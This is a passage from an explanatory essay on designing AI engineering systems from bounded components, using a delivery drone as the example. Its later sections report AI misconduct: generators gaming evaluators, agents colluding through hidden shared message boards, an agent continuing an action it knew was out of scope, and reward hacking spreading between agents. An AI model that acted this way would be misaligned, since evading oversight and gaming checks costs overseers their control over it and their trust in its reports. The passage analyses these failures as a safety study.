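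This approach suits testing and criticism well, because the job there is to predict. It suits the generator less well, because proposing a good layout means choosing, and somebody has to build the part that chooses. The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no trained system to compare with MONA's experiments. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. As in the selection argument, a network trained to predict may still learn behaviours that merely correlate with good predictions, and its developers will have to look for them as they would in any other component.

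### Whether one component contains the whole problem

All of this assumes that a component can be both safe and useful, which Ngo doubts. In *Comments on CAIS*, he summarizes his objections to Drexler as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make individually safe, and weak services are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent. He accepts that many services can be trained to be bounded and short-sighted. But he notes that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If AI services need similar faculties too, he argues, it would be more efficient to merge them into one system that picks up new tasks as quickly as a person does, and that system would no longer look like a service.

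The industry has largely gone the way Ngo expected, with general models that developers adapt by changing the prompt, so the first half of his dilemma is the more pressing one for builders today. But a component can be powerful because it knows a great deal, plans far ahead, or has access to money and machines, and it can have one of these without the others. The layout generator needs to know as much as possible about motors, but it doesn't need to plan more than an hour ahead or spend the firm's money. Ngo's dilemma is weakest for components like this and strongest for tasks that need deep knowledge, long plans and wide access at once.

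Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) made a blunter version of the objection in reply to Drexler. He expected that splitting an intelligent system into services would either leave out the core of intelligence, making the separate AIs irrelevant, or leave one of them with enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem, including the hard parts.

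David Dalrymple largely agreed about the silo. He had proposed the Open Agency Architecture, which is related in spirit to Drexler's open agency but uses much more formal mathematics. In his scheme, people and AI systems first build a formal model of the relevant science, and a powerful AI then does the engineering. The general intelligence would end up in the engineering step. A formal specification and model-checking keep it to its task. In model-checking, software verifies mathematically that a design meets the specification in every state the model allows. Dalrymple also accepted that his scheme avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system that humanity would gladly defer to forever. He saw the scheme as a compromise for a world with little time.

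A critic in the same discussion thought this definition made the problem too easy. The critic said the hard part is building a system that acquires understanding people don't have, in whatever fields an impressive task requires, without killing people. The critic added that the AI would already face this difficulty while working out the science. Dalrymple replied that the scientific step would mostly consolidate what is already known. He thought faster-than-human ingenuity was needed more in engineering than in new science.

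For a delivery drone, Dalrymple is surely right about the science, since carrying 2 kg of medicine across a town requires no new physics. His answer also changes what the builder has to trust. If software can prove that the latch controller never releases a parcel above three metres, the proof holds whatever the aims of the component that wrote the controller. Soares's silo may be dangerous, but it can cause harm only through a design that passes the check or through what the component does while running. Limits on the component's access are meant to address the second risk.

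The protection extends only to what the specification covers. A proof about the latch applies only to the specified heights and speeds, and it relies on a model of the drone that may be wrong. It doesn't cover a child grabbing the parcel while it is still attached unless the model includes that case. In cases the proof doesn't cover, a capable component with aims of its own could cause harm deliberately, and a component without such aims could cause it by mistake.

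## Generating designs and testing them

Once each component has its limits, the generator and the tester can start looking for a drone. Their cycle of proposing and testing is called *generate-and-test*, and for the pharmacy's drone it could run like this:

1. *Propose.* The generator produces a batch of layouts from the specification, the parts catalogue and the best layouts so far.
2. *Discard.* Quick rules throw out layouts that can't work, such as one with overlapping propellers.
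3. *Simulate.* The tester predicts the flight time, noise and cost of each remaining layout.
4. *Score.* The tester compares the predictions with the specification and records how far each layout passes or misses every limit.
5. *Keep.* The system drops layouts that miss a limit, along with any layout that another one beats outright.
6. *Repeat.* The survivors go back to the generator as starting points, until the hour is up or several rounds bring no improvement.

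One layout beats another outright, or *dominates* it, if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With every objective f written so that lower is better, x dominates y if

fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(y) for at least one i

A layout is *Pareto-optimal* if no other feasible layout dominates it. Suppose the specification requires at least 25 minutes of hovering and allows at most 65 decibels:

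| Layout | Hover time | Noise | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 min | 62 dB | $2,400 | Keep |
| B | 27 min | 58 dB | $3,100 | Keep |
| C | 31 min | 61 dB | $3,000 | Keep |
| D | 26 min | 63 dB | $2,900 | Drop, because A is quieter and cheaper |
| E | 22 min | 55 dB | $2,000 | Drop, because it can't hover long enough |

B costs $700 more than A but is better by four decibels and one minute. To use a single weighted score, the pharmacy would have to decide in advance how many dollars a decibel is worth, and it may not know that until it sees the options.

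The set of survivors can grow too large to be useful. If scores on different objectives were unrelated, about 6 of 200 layouts would survive with two objectives, 18 with three and 39 with four. A builder who wants a short list for people to review can turn some objectives into limits, for example by giving no credit for flight time beyond 25 minutes.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that runs this kind of loop on computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a program and scores it. Language models propose changes to the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best ones go into a database that supplies the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs return to the database, and that the selection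 rules preserve some variety so the search doesn't narrow to variations on one idea.

AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an AI chip, a change that had to pass separate checks that the circuit still worked correctly. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had improved a neural network for planning power flows on electricity grids, raising its rate of finding feasible solutions from 14% to over 88%.

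Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. The language model usually wrote search programs rather than solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates that needed little compute. A drone generator could do the same by writing a program that tries combinations of catalogue parts, instead of suggesting layouts one at a time.

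They also found that the form of the score matters. In one problem, which asked for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the more obvious count of touching pairs, because it also rewarded getting closer. For the drone, a layout with 24.4 minutes of hovering should likewise score better than one with 15, even though both fail. The system can keep a few near misses, clearly marked as failures, for the generator to work on.

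Expert advice made a large difference too. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve got stuck well short of the best known construction. When the researchers told it how good a construction was possible, but not how to build one, it made progress immediately and eventually reached that standard. An engineer might similarly help the generator by telling it that a rival's drone hovers for 35 minutes.

AlphaEvolve is good evidence that inventive design work doesn't need a component with aims of its own. In each step, a language model receives some earlier programs and returns a change, and the evaluator only runs code. The system's persistence comes from its database and selection rules, which are ordinary software, although Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve an agent. But the evidence is limited to problems that a computer can score. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right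 combination of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

### Errors in long chains

Bad proposals do little harm in AlphaEvolve because the evaluator discards them. In other parts of a design job, each step uses the result of the one before, so a single error spoils everything after it. If each step is right 99% of the time and nobody checks the work, the probability that 100 steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%.

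*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) addresses this problem with a three-part system called MAKER. The first part splits the task into the smallest possible steps and gives each step to a fresh language model call, along with only the information that step needs. The second runs several calls on the same step and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. The third discards any answer that is suspiciously long or in the wrong format, because such answers tend to come from faulty reasoning.

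To see how much the voting helps, suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

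p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The formula gives these chances of getting every move right:

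| Accuracy of one vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Almost 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

The extra reliability takes little extra computation. A step takes about k/(2p−1) votes on average, so at 99% accuracy, raising the required lead from three to four increases the number of votes by only a third. Large steps take far more computation, however, because two long answers rarely match exactly. By the researchers' cost formula, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would multiply the cost about 23,000 times at the same accuracy and lead.

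For the full run they used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model that made roughly one error per thousand moves, and required a lead of three. Each call gave the model the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. MAKER discarded answers longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Other researchers had found that leading models, working alone, almost never solved the puzzle with more than five or six disks.

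A short computer program also solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to measure whether language models can carry out a known plan, which is a narrower job than engineering, where somebody first has to find the plan. They also discuss a more general version of their method, in which models also vote on how to split a task, but the only test of it they report is multiplying large numbers.

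Voting also works only when separate calls can give the same answer. Nearly all of ten calls for the next move in the puzzle will give the same move, but ten calls for a good motor arm may give ten different, sound designs. A vote among those would never finish, or would pick the most conventional arm, so generate-and-test is better suited to designing the arm.

For engineering, the most dangerous assumption is that errors are independent. In the Hanoi run, more moves began with two wrong votes than independent errors would produce, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced this clustering. But a model that has learned something false about how batteries behave in frost might give the right answer only 40% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right one then wins 23% of the time, and if it needs a lead of ten, 1.7%.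 More voting therefore makes the mistake more likely to be accepted, and one such step is enough to ruin a process with a million correct ones.

Some engineering jobs do meet the conditions. Suppose the parts catalogue covers 400 motors, and the tester needs five figures from each data sheet. At 99% accuracy, a single reading of all 2,000 figures would contain about 20 errors. Requiring a lead of three votes for each figure would reduce the chance of even one error to about 0.2%, if the errors were independent. Voting would not correct a misprint in a data sheet, because every accurate reading would repeat it.

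### Tests that cover several parts at once

Voting settles one question at a time, but many engineering tests cover several parts together. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) used the mathematics of error-correcting codes to develop a theory for such cases. They describe a task as a set of linked true-or-false claims, and each check as a test of a few claims at once.

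Suppose the claims are that the drone's battery, motors, propellers and frame each work properly, and a hover test needs all four. Passing the test shows that all four parts work, but failing it shows only that at least one is bad. We can trace the failure to the battery only if other tests have already cleared the motors, propellers and frame.

The system can get stuck, for example when the battery and the motors are both in doubt and every available test uses both. The components can then exchange results indefinitely without finding the fault. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik show that small clusters like this can make an otherwise good system fail, and that well-chosen extra checks remove them. Here, one bench test of a motor on a laboratory power supply would be more useful than another hundred hover tests. A builder can look for such clusters before work starts by listing which parts each test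 covers.

The theory allows for three kinds of failure: a component may give no answer, a test may give no result, and a message may get lost or arrive in a form that the receiver can't use. These don't combine into one overall error rate, so each may need its own remedy. For example, a better language model won't help much if the simulator keeps timing out.

The theory also assumes that any result that arrives is correct. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik say that it doesn't cover confident mistakes or failures shared by several components. They give the example of a program that passes every test but is still wrong. This omission is serious for a design system, because a generator that searches hard enough will tend to find designs that pass the tests but are wrong.

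### Designs that exploit the tests

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked only separate points for a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a quantity being positive. Similarly, if a drone tester checks frames for vibration at only ten rotor speeds, the highest-scoring frame could be a very light one that shakes itself apart at a speed between two of them.

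This can happen without anything in the system trying to cheat, because choosing the highest score favors designs that the simulator overrates. If 200 layouts would all really hover for 24 minutes, and the simulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of two minutes, the best of the 200 will appear to hover for about 29.5 minutes and pass the 25-minute test. With 2,000 such layouts, the best will appear to hover for about 31 minutes, so a larger search makes the winning score less reliable.

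Hiding the tester's settings from the generator doesn't solve this, because the selection happens after the generator has finished. A better remedy is to test the finalists again with a different simulator. If its errors are unrelated to the first simulator's, its estimate for the winner will, on average, be back at 24 minutes. Two simulators that use the same battery model will share its errors, so someone eventually has to measure a real battery.

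*ThetaEvolve* (2025), a study of a similar system, describes the user's job as designing an "unhackable evaluator" by hand, including how it handles unusual cases. That is a reasonable goal for a precisely defined mathematical problem, but for a flying machine it would require a simulator with no exploitable errors, which nobody has.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Even a perfect simulator tests only what someone asked it to test. Suppose the drone's specification covers flight time, noise and cost. The search may put the battery in the middle of the frame, where it balances well but a pharmacist has to unscrew two arms to change it. No test fails, because no requirement covers changing the battery.

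Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve have had the same difficulty. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a project in algebraic geometry, the most time-consuming work was revising the scoring set-up until it matched the mathematical goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use the system, describes months of reworking problem statements and discovering hidden constraints. But Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem within a few hours. Both accounts are probably right, because a first version of a score is quick to write, while one that captures what the user wants can take much longer. A firm that budgets only for the first version could end up with a drone that scores well but that its customers dislike.

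Tests written by the component under test have a similar weakness. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write control software for simulated equipment, such as a tank with a pump. The pump had to start when the level fell below 30, stop when it rose above 80, and stay as it was in between. A model might test only the low and high levels, and both tests could pass even though its program switches the pump off at 50. The researchers call this a "false green".

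In the main experiment, each model could write and run its own tests, but hidden tests decided whether it had succeeded. GPT-5.4 passed in 14 of 15 runs and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 8 of 15. The exact rates are uncertain with so few runs, but the results show why a component's own tests shouldn't decide whether its work is finished. The hidden tests were fair because each one traced back to a requirement in the written brief. A builder should base hidden tests on the brief too, because otherwise the generator fails on requirements it was never given.

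### Models that run and still fail

Much of a design system's testing depends on simulation models, which AI components may also have to build. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do this on 101 tasks in Simulink, a program in which engineers model machines and control systems by connecting blocks. One task, similar to the drone example, is to model an electric aircraft and show how its range depends on the battery and the payload. The model has to include the mass that a bigger battery adds as well as the energy.

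A model first had to exist, then run, and then have the required parts and connections. Models that passed all three checks went through simulated situations, including faults and load changes, and received a score out of 100.

| System | Delivered a model | Model ran | Had the required parts and connections | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% | 42.9 |
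| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.7% | 75.6% | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.0% | 88.1% | 61.4% | 28.4 |
| Human-built reference models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.0 |

Anyone who checked only whether GPT-5.5's models ran would have thought it had nearly finished the benchmark. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both date from spring 2026, and newer systems may well score higher, but the gap between models that run and models that meet the requirements is a reason for caution with any AI system.

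The results by field are worrying for the drone. In aerospace, 90% of Opus's models had the required parts and connections, but those models averaged only 47 out of 100. In battery systems, the figures were 87% and 38. These models had nothing obviously missing but gave poor results when conditions changed, so a tester built from them would mislead its users.

Resemblance to a known good model, or reference, is a poor test for a reviewer to use when approving a new one. In one run, experts judged 39 of Opus's models to be built much like the reference, but seven of these scored zero. One of the seven was a robot arm that had a recognisable chain of joints from base to gripper but faulty connections inside. A model of an electric aircraft scored 80 even though it was built quite differently from the reference.

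Zhang and colleagues' scoring method is worth copying because it keeps a strength from hiding a serious weakness. It multiplies up to six scores, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If a drone gets 100 for hovering and 4 for handling gusts, with equal weights, the method gives √(100 × 4) = 20, while the ordinary average is 52. Two experts who had not seen the scores ranked a sample of 30 models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94).

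Zhang and colleagues also repeated ten tasks on which Opus had done well, but without letting it run simulations. Its average score fell from 78.5 to 7.9. Part of the fall came from runs in which Opus delivered no model at all, and the researchers had picked tasks that it was good at. Even so, a fall that large strongly supports running simulations throughout the design loop instead of only as a final check.

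### Cheap rules before expensive simulations

Simulation is slow, so a good loop removes obvious failures first. If a detailed simulation takes ten minutes, simulating 200 layouts takes 33 hours. If quick rules can reject 150 of them in under a minute, simulating the remaining 50 takes a little over eight hours.

Such rules need a design that software can read. Song (2026) argues in *Engineering as Code* that drawings and 3D models are a poor basis for checking because they record shapes but not intentions. Software that finds a pipe passing through a wall can't tell whether the pipe is supposed to be there, so it reports many harmless overlaps, and designers learn to ignore its reports. Song proposes describing a design in text files that specify what each part is, what it connects to and where it goes. A file for the drone would record that the latch bolts to the frame, so the checker would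 treat contact between the two as intended.

The checks run in layers. The first confirm that the files are readable and complete. Others confirm that every part mentioned exists, that connectors match, that the power supply can carry its load and that no two parts occupy the same space. Exact geometry, physical simulation and an expert's approval come afterwards and are outside the checker. An authorised engineer could waive a rule, but would have to record the reason and any extra tests that the waiver makes necessary. (The prototype can skip rules but doesn't yet keep these records.)

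To test the checker, Song put 15 errors into a correct design for racks of telecommunications equipment. The errors included mismatched connectors, overloaded power outlets and two servers in the same slot. The checker found all 15 with no false alarms, and running its 30 rules took less than 200 milliseconds.

This result is useful but limited. Song chose errors of kinds that the rules already covered, so the test shows that the rules work as written, but not how many mistakes in a real project would break no rule. Song also didn't compare the checker with existing tools. A second sample design, for a data centre, passed only after Song corrected two faults in the checker: a rule that misread empty values and a step that lost some of the parts' positions.

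The rack design produced one warning, that the gap between two racks was minus 600 mm when the minimum was 600 mm. A negative gap would mean the racks overlap, so either the design or the calculation was probably wrong, yet the checker treated it as minor. Builders can look for this sort of problem in any tester by giving it designs with deliberate errors. For the drone, they could submit a layout with a cracked arm or a battery with half the stated capacity, and see whether the system rejects it and gives the right reason.

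### How a proof differs from a design

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes test a result conclusively. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a general construction for one problem, a second AI system to prove that it worked, and a third to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They didn't need to trust any of the three systems, because a faulty proof would have failed the check. In a harder version of the problem, the proof was too difficult to translate, so they had to check it themselves.

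Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, separated searching from checking in a similar way. They wanted to lower the proven upper limit on how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers must grow with their size. The search adjusted about seven million numbers using fast, slightly inexact arithmetic. They then certified the result with exact fractions, so that no rounding error could have produced it. The limit on the exponent fell only from 2.371339 to 2.371177, and in almost any engineering problem a gain that small would be smaller than the simulator's error.

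Passing a reliable check is strong evidence for a candidate, however it was produced. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how far to trust AI-assisted findings, makes this point and adds that fields such as medicine and ecology often lack cheap, clear and accurate checks. Engineering has such checks for some questions but not others. A computer can determine whether the parts list adds up to 5.56 kg, or whether a latch controller meets a formal rule. It can only estimate how the drone will behave in a gust, and it can't determine whether the pharmacy's customers will find the noise acceptable.

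A flight test is the closest equivalent to a proof checker in drone design, but it establishes much less. If a prototype hovers for 26 minutes on a mild afternoon, the test shows what one drone did with one new battery. We can still only predict whether the twentieth drone will do the same in January with a battery that has been charged 300 times.

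## Coordinating the components without creating an agent

Suppose the prototype hovers for only 22 minutes on a frosty morning. The battery component could choose a bigger pack, the frame component could save weight, or the pharmacy could accept shorter trips in winter. Each component can work out its own option, but none can choose between the options, because each is given only its own part of the job. A coordinator has to read the test result, decide what to try next, hand out the work and combine the results.

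The coordinator also has to keep the work consistent over time. *Homo Agenticus*, an essay on firms of AI agents, argues that such a firm needs roles, shared records, approvals and a way to escalate problems. Prompts alone can't supply these, because a prompt doesn't bind later agents. If the battery component switches to a heavier cell on Tuesday, a frame component that starts afresh on Wednesday needs a record of the change and an instruction to read it.

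### Three ways to coordinate

| Coordinator | How it decides | Gains | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Ordinary software follows steps that people wrote beforehand | Engineers can read every rule before the job starts | It stops, or does something foolish, in a case nobody foresaw |
| Planner for one job | A language model writes and revises a plan for one project, then ends | It can respond to surprises | It may plan badly, or find an unwanted way to score well within the job |
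| Standing coordinator | One system runs all the firm's projects, with a memory and a budget | It learns from each project and can move resources between them | It has lasting influence, and a use for more of it |

A fixed workflow suits the cycle of proposing and testing, where the next step is nearly always the same. It works less well in the frosty morning example. With ten pass-or-fail tests, a layout can fail 1,023 combinations of tests, and the right fix for a layout that is both too heavy and too loud may not be to combine the fixes for each problem. A planner could notice that smaller propellers would save weight but make the noise worse. RocketAgent's single planning agent did this kind of work when it went back and changed the engine's fuel mixture.

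A standing coordinator might learn over several projects that the frame component's weight estimates are usually 8% too low. A firm can get most of the benefit of that lesson by having someone write the correction into the library, where an engineer can check it. A standing coordinator is easier to justify when the lessons are too numerous or too vague to write down.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) offers another way to compare these choices, based on where control sits. It divides a system built on a language model into a learned core, which writes plans and tool requests, and an engineered runtime, the ordinary software that carries out those requests. The boundary between them is the "Cartesian cut", named after Descartes' division of mind from body. Permissions, stopping rules, retries and the memory format can be handled on either side. For example, an engineer can change "give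 up after 20 failed layouts" by editing a line of code if the rule is in the runtime, but if the core determines when to give up, that behavior is stored in the model's weights.

Keeping control in the runtime has drawbacks. The model receives only the information that the runtime writes into its prompt, and small changes to the format can alter its behaviour, so a planner might do worse after somebody renames a column in the test report. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will shift into the learned core unless developers deliberately resist this, because they increasingly train models on the outcomes of long jobs with tools. Such training can improve how a model decides when to stop and recovers from errors, but it can also lead the model to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks. A firm that upgrades its planner should therefore test the old limits again, even if the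 code that enforces them has not changed.

### Ngo's argument about the coordinator

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argues that even if developers build useful services that are each safely bounded, the danger may return in whatever combines them.

1. Combining services to perform an unfamiliar task requires a broad understanding of the world.
2. It also requires superhuman planning, and probably arbitrarily long episodes, so that the coordinator can carry out a complex plan and monitor it. (An episode is the stretch of activity that training treats as one attempt.) Training may not keep it as short-sighted as the other services.
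3. If the coordinator is goal-oriented, it can use the services for its own goals. Drexler's approach assumes that some combination of services will perform well on most complex tasks, and that would include tasks the coordinator set for itself.

The last step makes the argument awkward for Drexler, because the more useful the services are, the more a misguided coordinator could do with them. A latch-design service that pursued goals other than its assigned task could still only submit latch designs, but a coordinator that did so could use other services to write software, draft letters and order parts.

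Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the coordinator would itself consist of bounded services. Drexler's Future of Humanity Institute report does describe coordination this way. It counts choosing and configuring services, supplying them with resources, monitoring their quality and upgrading them as separate tasks, each limited in scope and duration. After the frosty test flight, the work might go like this:

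- A diagnosis service compares the flight log with the prediction and returns a ranked list of causes.
- A planning service takes the list and proposes three revised plans, with costs.
- An engineer picks one.
- An allocation service turns it into assignments within the remaining budget.
- A monitor compares the results with the plan, and stops the work if the money runs out.

The service that wrote the plan ran for only two minutes, though the plan may last for weeks, and only the project record connects one call with the next. Developers can train each service on its own short task, so none of them needs the long training episodes that worry Ngo. But the whole system still acts over a long period, so splitting up the coordinator doesn't by itself rule out an agent.

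Ngo says that if the coordinator can be split up like this, the real disagreement is over how competitive the split would be. The planning service has to recover from the record what a continuous coordinator would remember. Suppose the team considered a winged drone in the second week and rejected it because the pharmacy's yard is too small for a landing run. If the record contains only "wings: rejected", a new planner may waste a day on wings when range becomes a problem. If the record explains every decision in detail, each call has more to read, and somebody still has to guess which details will matter later.

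Ngo's argument is strongest for a coordinator that must handle arbitrary tasks. A firm that designs delivery drones only needs a coordinator for drone projects, where the surprises mostly involve weight, noise and cost, and it can hand very unusual cases to an engineer. A company that sells coordination for every kind of project can't narrow the job so easily, so it has more reason to train one broad system over long episodes.

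### Whether a system of services has goals

Some discussions of AI safety assume that any set of highly capable AI systems will amount to a single agent. In section 6 of his report, Drexler calls the case for this assumption extraordinarily weak. That case relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler points out that a single service can meet these conditions trivially, since a component that acts only once has no other choices to be inconsistent with. Even when each component meets the conditions, the group as a whole may not meet them.

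Majority voting gives a simple example. Suppose three critics rank three layouts:

| Critic | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Wide quadcopter | Compact quadcopter | Winged drone |
| Cost | Compact quadcopter | Winged drone | Wide quadcopter |
| Flight time | Winged drone | Wide quadcopter | Compact quadcopter |

Each critic has a consistent ranking, but the three critics' majority votes form a cycle. The wide quadcopter beats the compact one by two votes to one, the compact one beats the winged drone, and the winged drone beats the wide quadcopter. No utility function *u* can represent the group's preferences, because it would need u(wide) > u(compact) > u(winged) > u(wide).

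Drexler adds that a client can consult one component about another's proposal, which would make no sense if the system were one entity. His argument refutes the claim that services *must* merge into a utility maximiser, but it doesn't show that they will be harmless, because a group can do damage without having consistent preferences. In practice, somebody also has to break ties. If the coordinator does so with a weighted score, the system does maximise that score, although only over the layouts it is given.

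Drexler notes that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler systems, and says that the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour must be a real concern. In section 14.8 he writes that the conditions for avoiding it call for further study. He also expects systems of services to show what he calls tropisms, by analogy with plants growing towards light. Useful software stays in use, and services that win work gain resources, so the system as a whole tends to preserve itself and grow. He compares this to an economy, which accumulates resources without having a will.

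In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler writes that agents may defend their goals against change, whereas generative planning models take goals as prompts. One reader replied that having many parts doesn't guarantee that a system's goals will be easy to change, since corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies can all have goals that are notoriously hard to change. Another pointed to the immense pressure on components to win larger budgets, even if each is mostly aligned. A third saw strong pressure against deception, because every deception leaves a record and people will stop using a model they catch deceiving them. That answers a worry about individual components, but not the objection about what the whole system does.

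A drone project could keep pursuing its original goal after the client's priorities change, even if no component is designed to preserve that goal. Suppose the pharmacy first asks for range and later decides that it cares more about noise. The library is full of long-range designs, so the generator keeps starting from them. The quick rules throw out layouts with small batteries. The monitor compares progress with the original plan and reports every quiet layout as a deviation. The system therefore keeps producing long-range drones, even though each component does its job correctly.

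A group of agents does not necessarily share its members' safety properties. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can form a group that doesn't. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise argues that an organisation's structure can fail even if safety training has perfectly aligned every agent in it. So an inspector who has tested every component of the drone system still has to test the assembled system.

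### Collusion among components

A related worry is that components might deliberately work together against the client. The generator could propose a flawed layout, for instance, and the critics could agree to approve it. Section 20 of Drexler's report argues that such collusion is fragile and easy to prevent, and lists conditions that help or hinder it:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
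|---|---|
| Few components have to take part | Many have to take part |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | One refusal is enough to spoil it |
| The components are alike | They differ in history, knowledge and objectives |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and in full view | Each decides once and can't see most of what the others do |
| All of them know that these conditions hold | They lack this common knowledge |

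Drexler argues that good design favours the right-hand column because diverse proposals and independent critics also improve the answers. The similarity of the critics matters most. If each of ten critics would go along with a deceptive layout 80% of the time, and they decide independently, all ten go along only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With ten copies of one model that always decide alike, that figure stays at 80%, so nine of the critics add no protection.

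Events in 2026 show how easily what the left-hand column describes can happen. According to Anderson, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were meant to work independently, but they used a shared software system as a message board. OpenAI cleared the original board without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again. The UK AI Security Institute found instances of an Anthropic model coordinating across separate test runs through public code repositories. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes an OpenAI agent that recognised an action as outside its intended scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

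OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents under an orchestrator played an important part in this deference. Redwood Research suggests that such training may produce a broad habit of obeying and copying peers, even misaligned ones. The habit helps drones follow a coordinator's assignments, but it becomes dangerous when the message comes from a faulty component.

These results count against the idea that collusion is fragile by default, because copies of one model with a shared workspace are the cheapest arrangement, and Drexler's later proposal allows a single model to fill every role. They don't refute his conditional claim, since the agents were similar, active at the same time and able to write where others could read. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for those tests and used models with fewer refusals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler relies on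 adversarial roles, diverse training and constrained communication to disrupt collusion. The last two would cost the drone's builder more, because it would need critics from a different developer and components with no common place to write except the project record.

### How cheating spreads

Bad habits can spread through a project record even when it is monitored. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 tool-using agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the expected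 wrong answer.

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

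To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This result fits with the team experiments but is weaker evidence of cause, because cheating neighbours were not assigned at random. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

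The experiments show that failures in a group of AI components are not independent, so any safety estimate that multiplies the components' separate error rates, like the 11% for ten independent critics, is unreliable. Catching a cheat also did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although nearly every copy was labeled "rejected".

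These results don't show that the agents shared a goal. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission and that the cheat supplies a working method, and neither explanation requires a shared goal. A group that aimed to cheat would presumably have kept cheating on other problems, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the network experiment. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is good evidence for starting components afresh between jobs.

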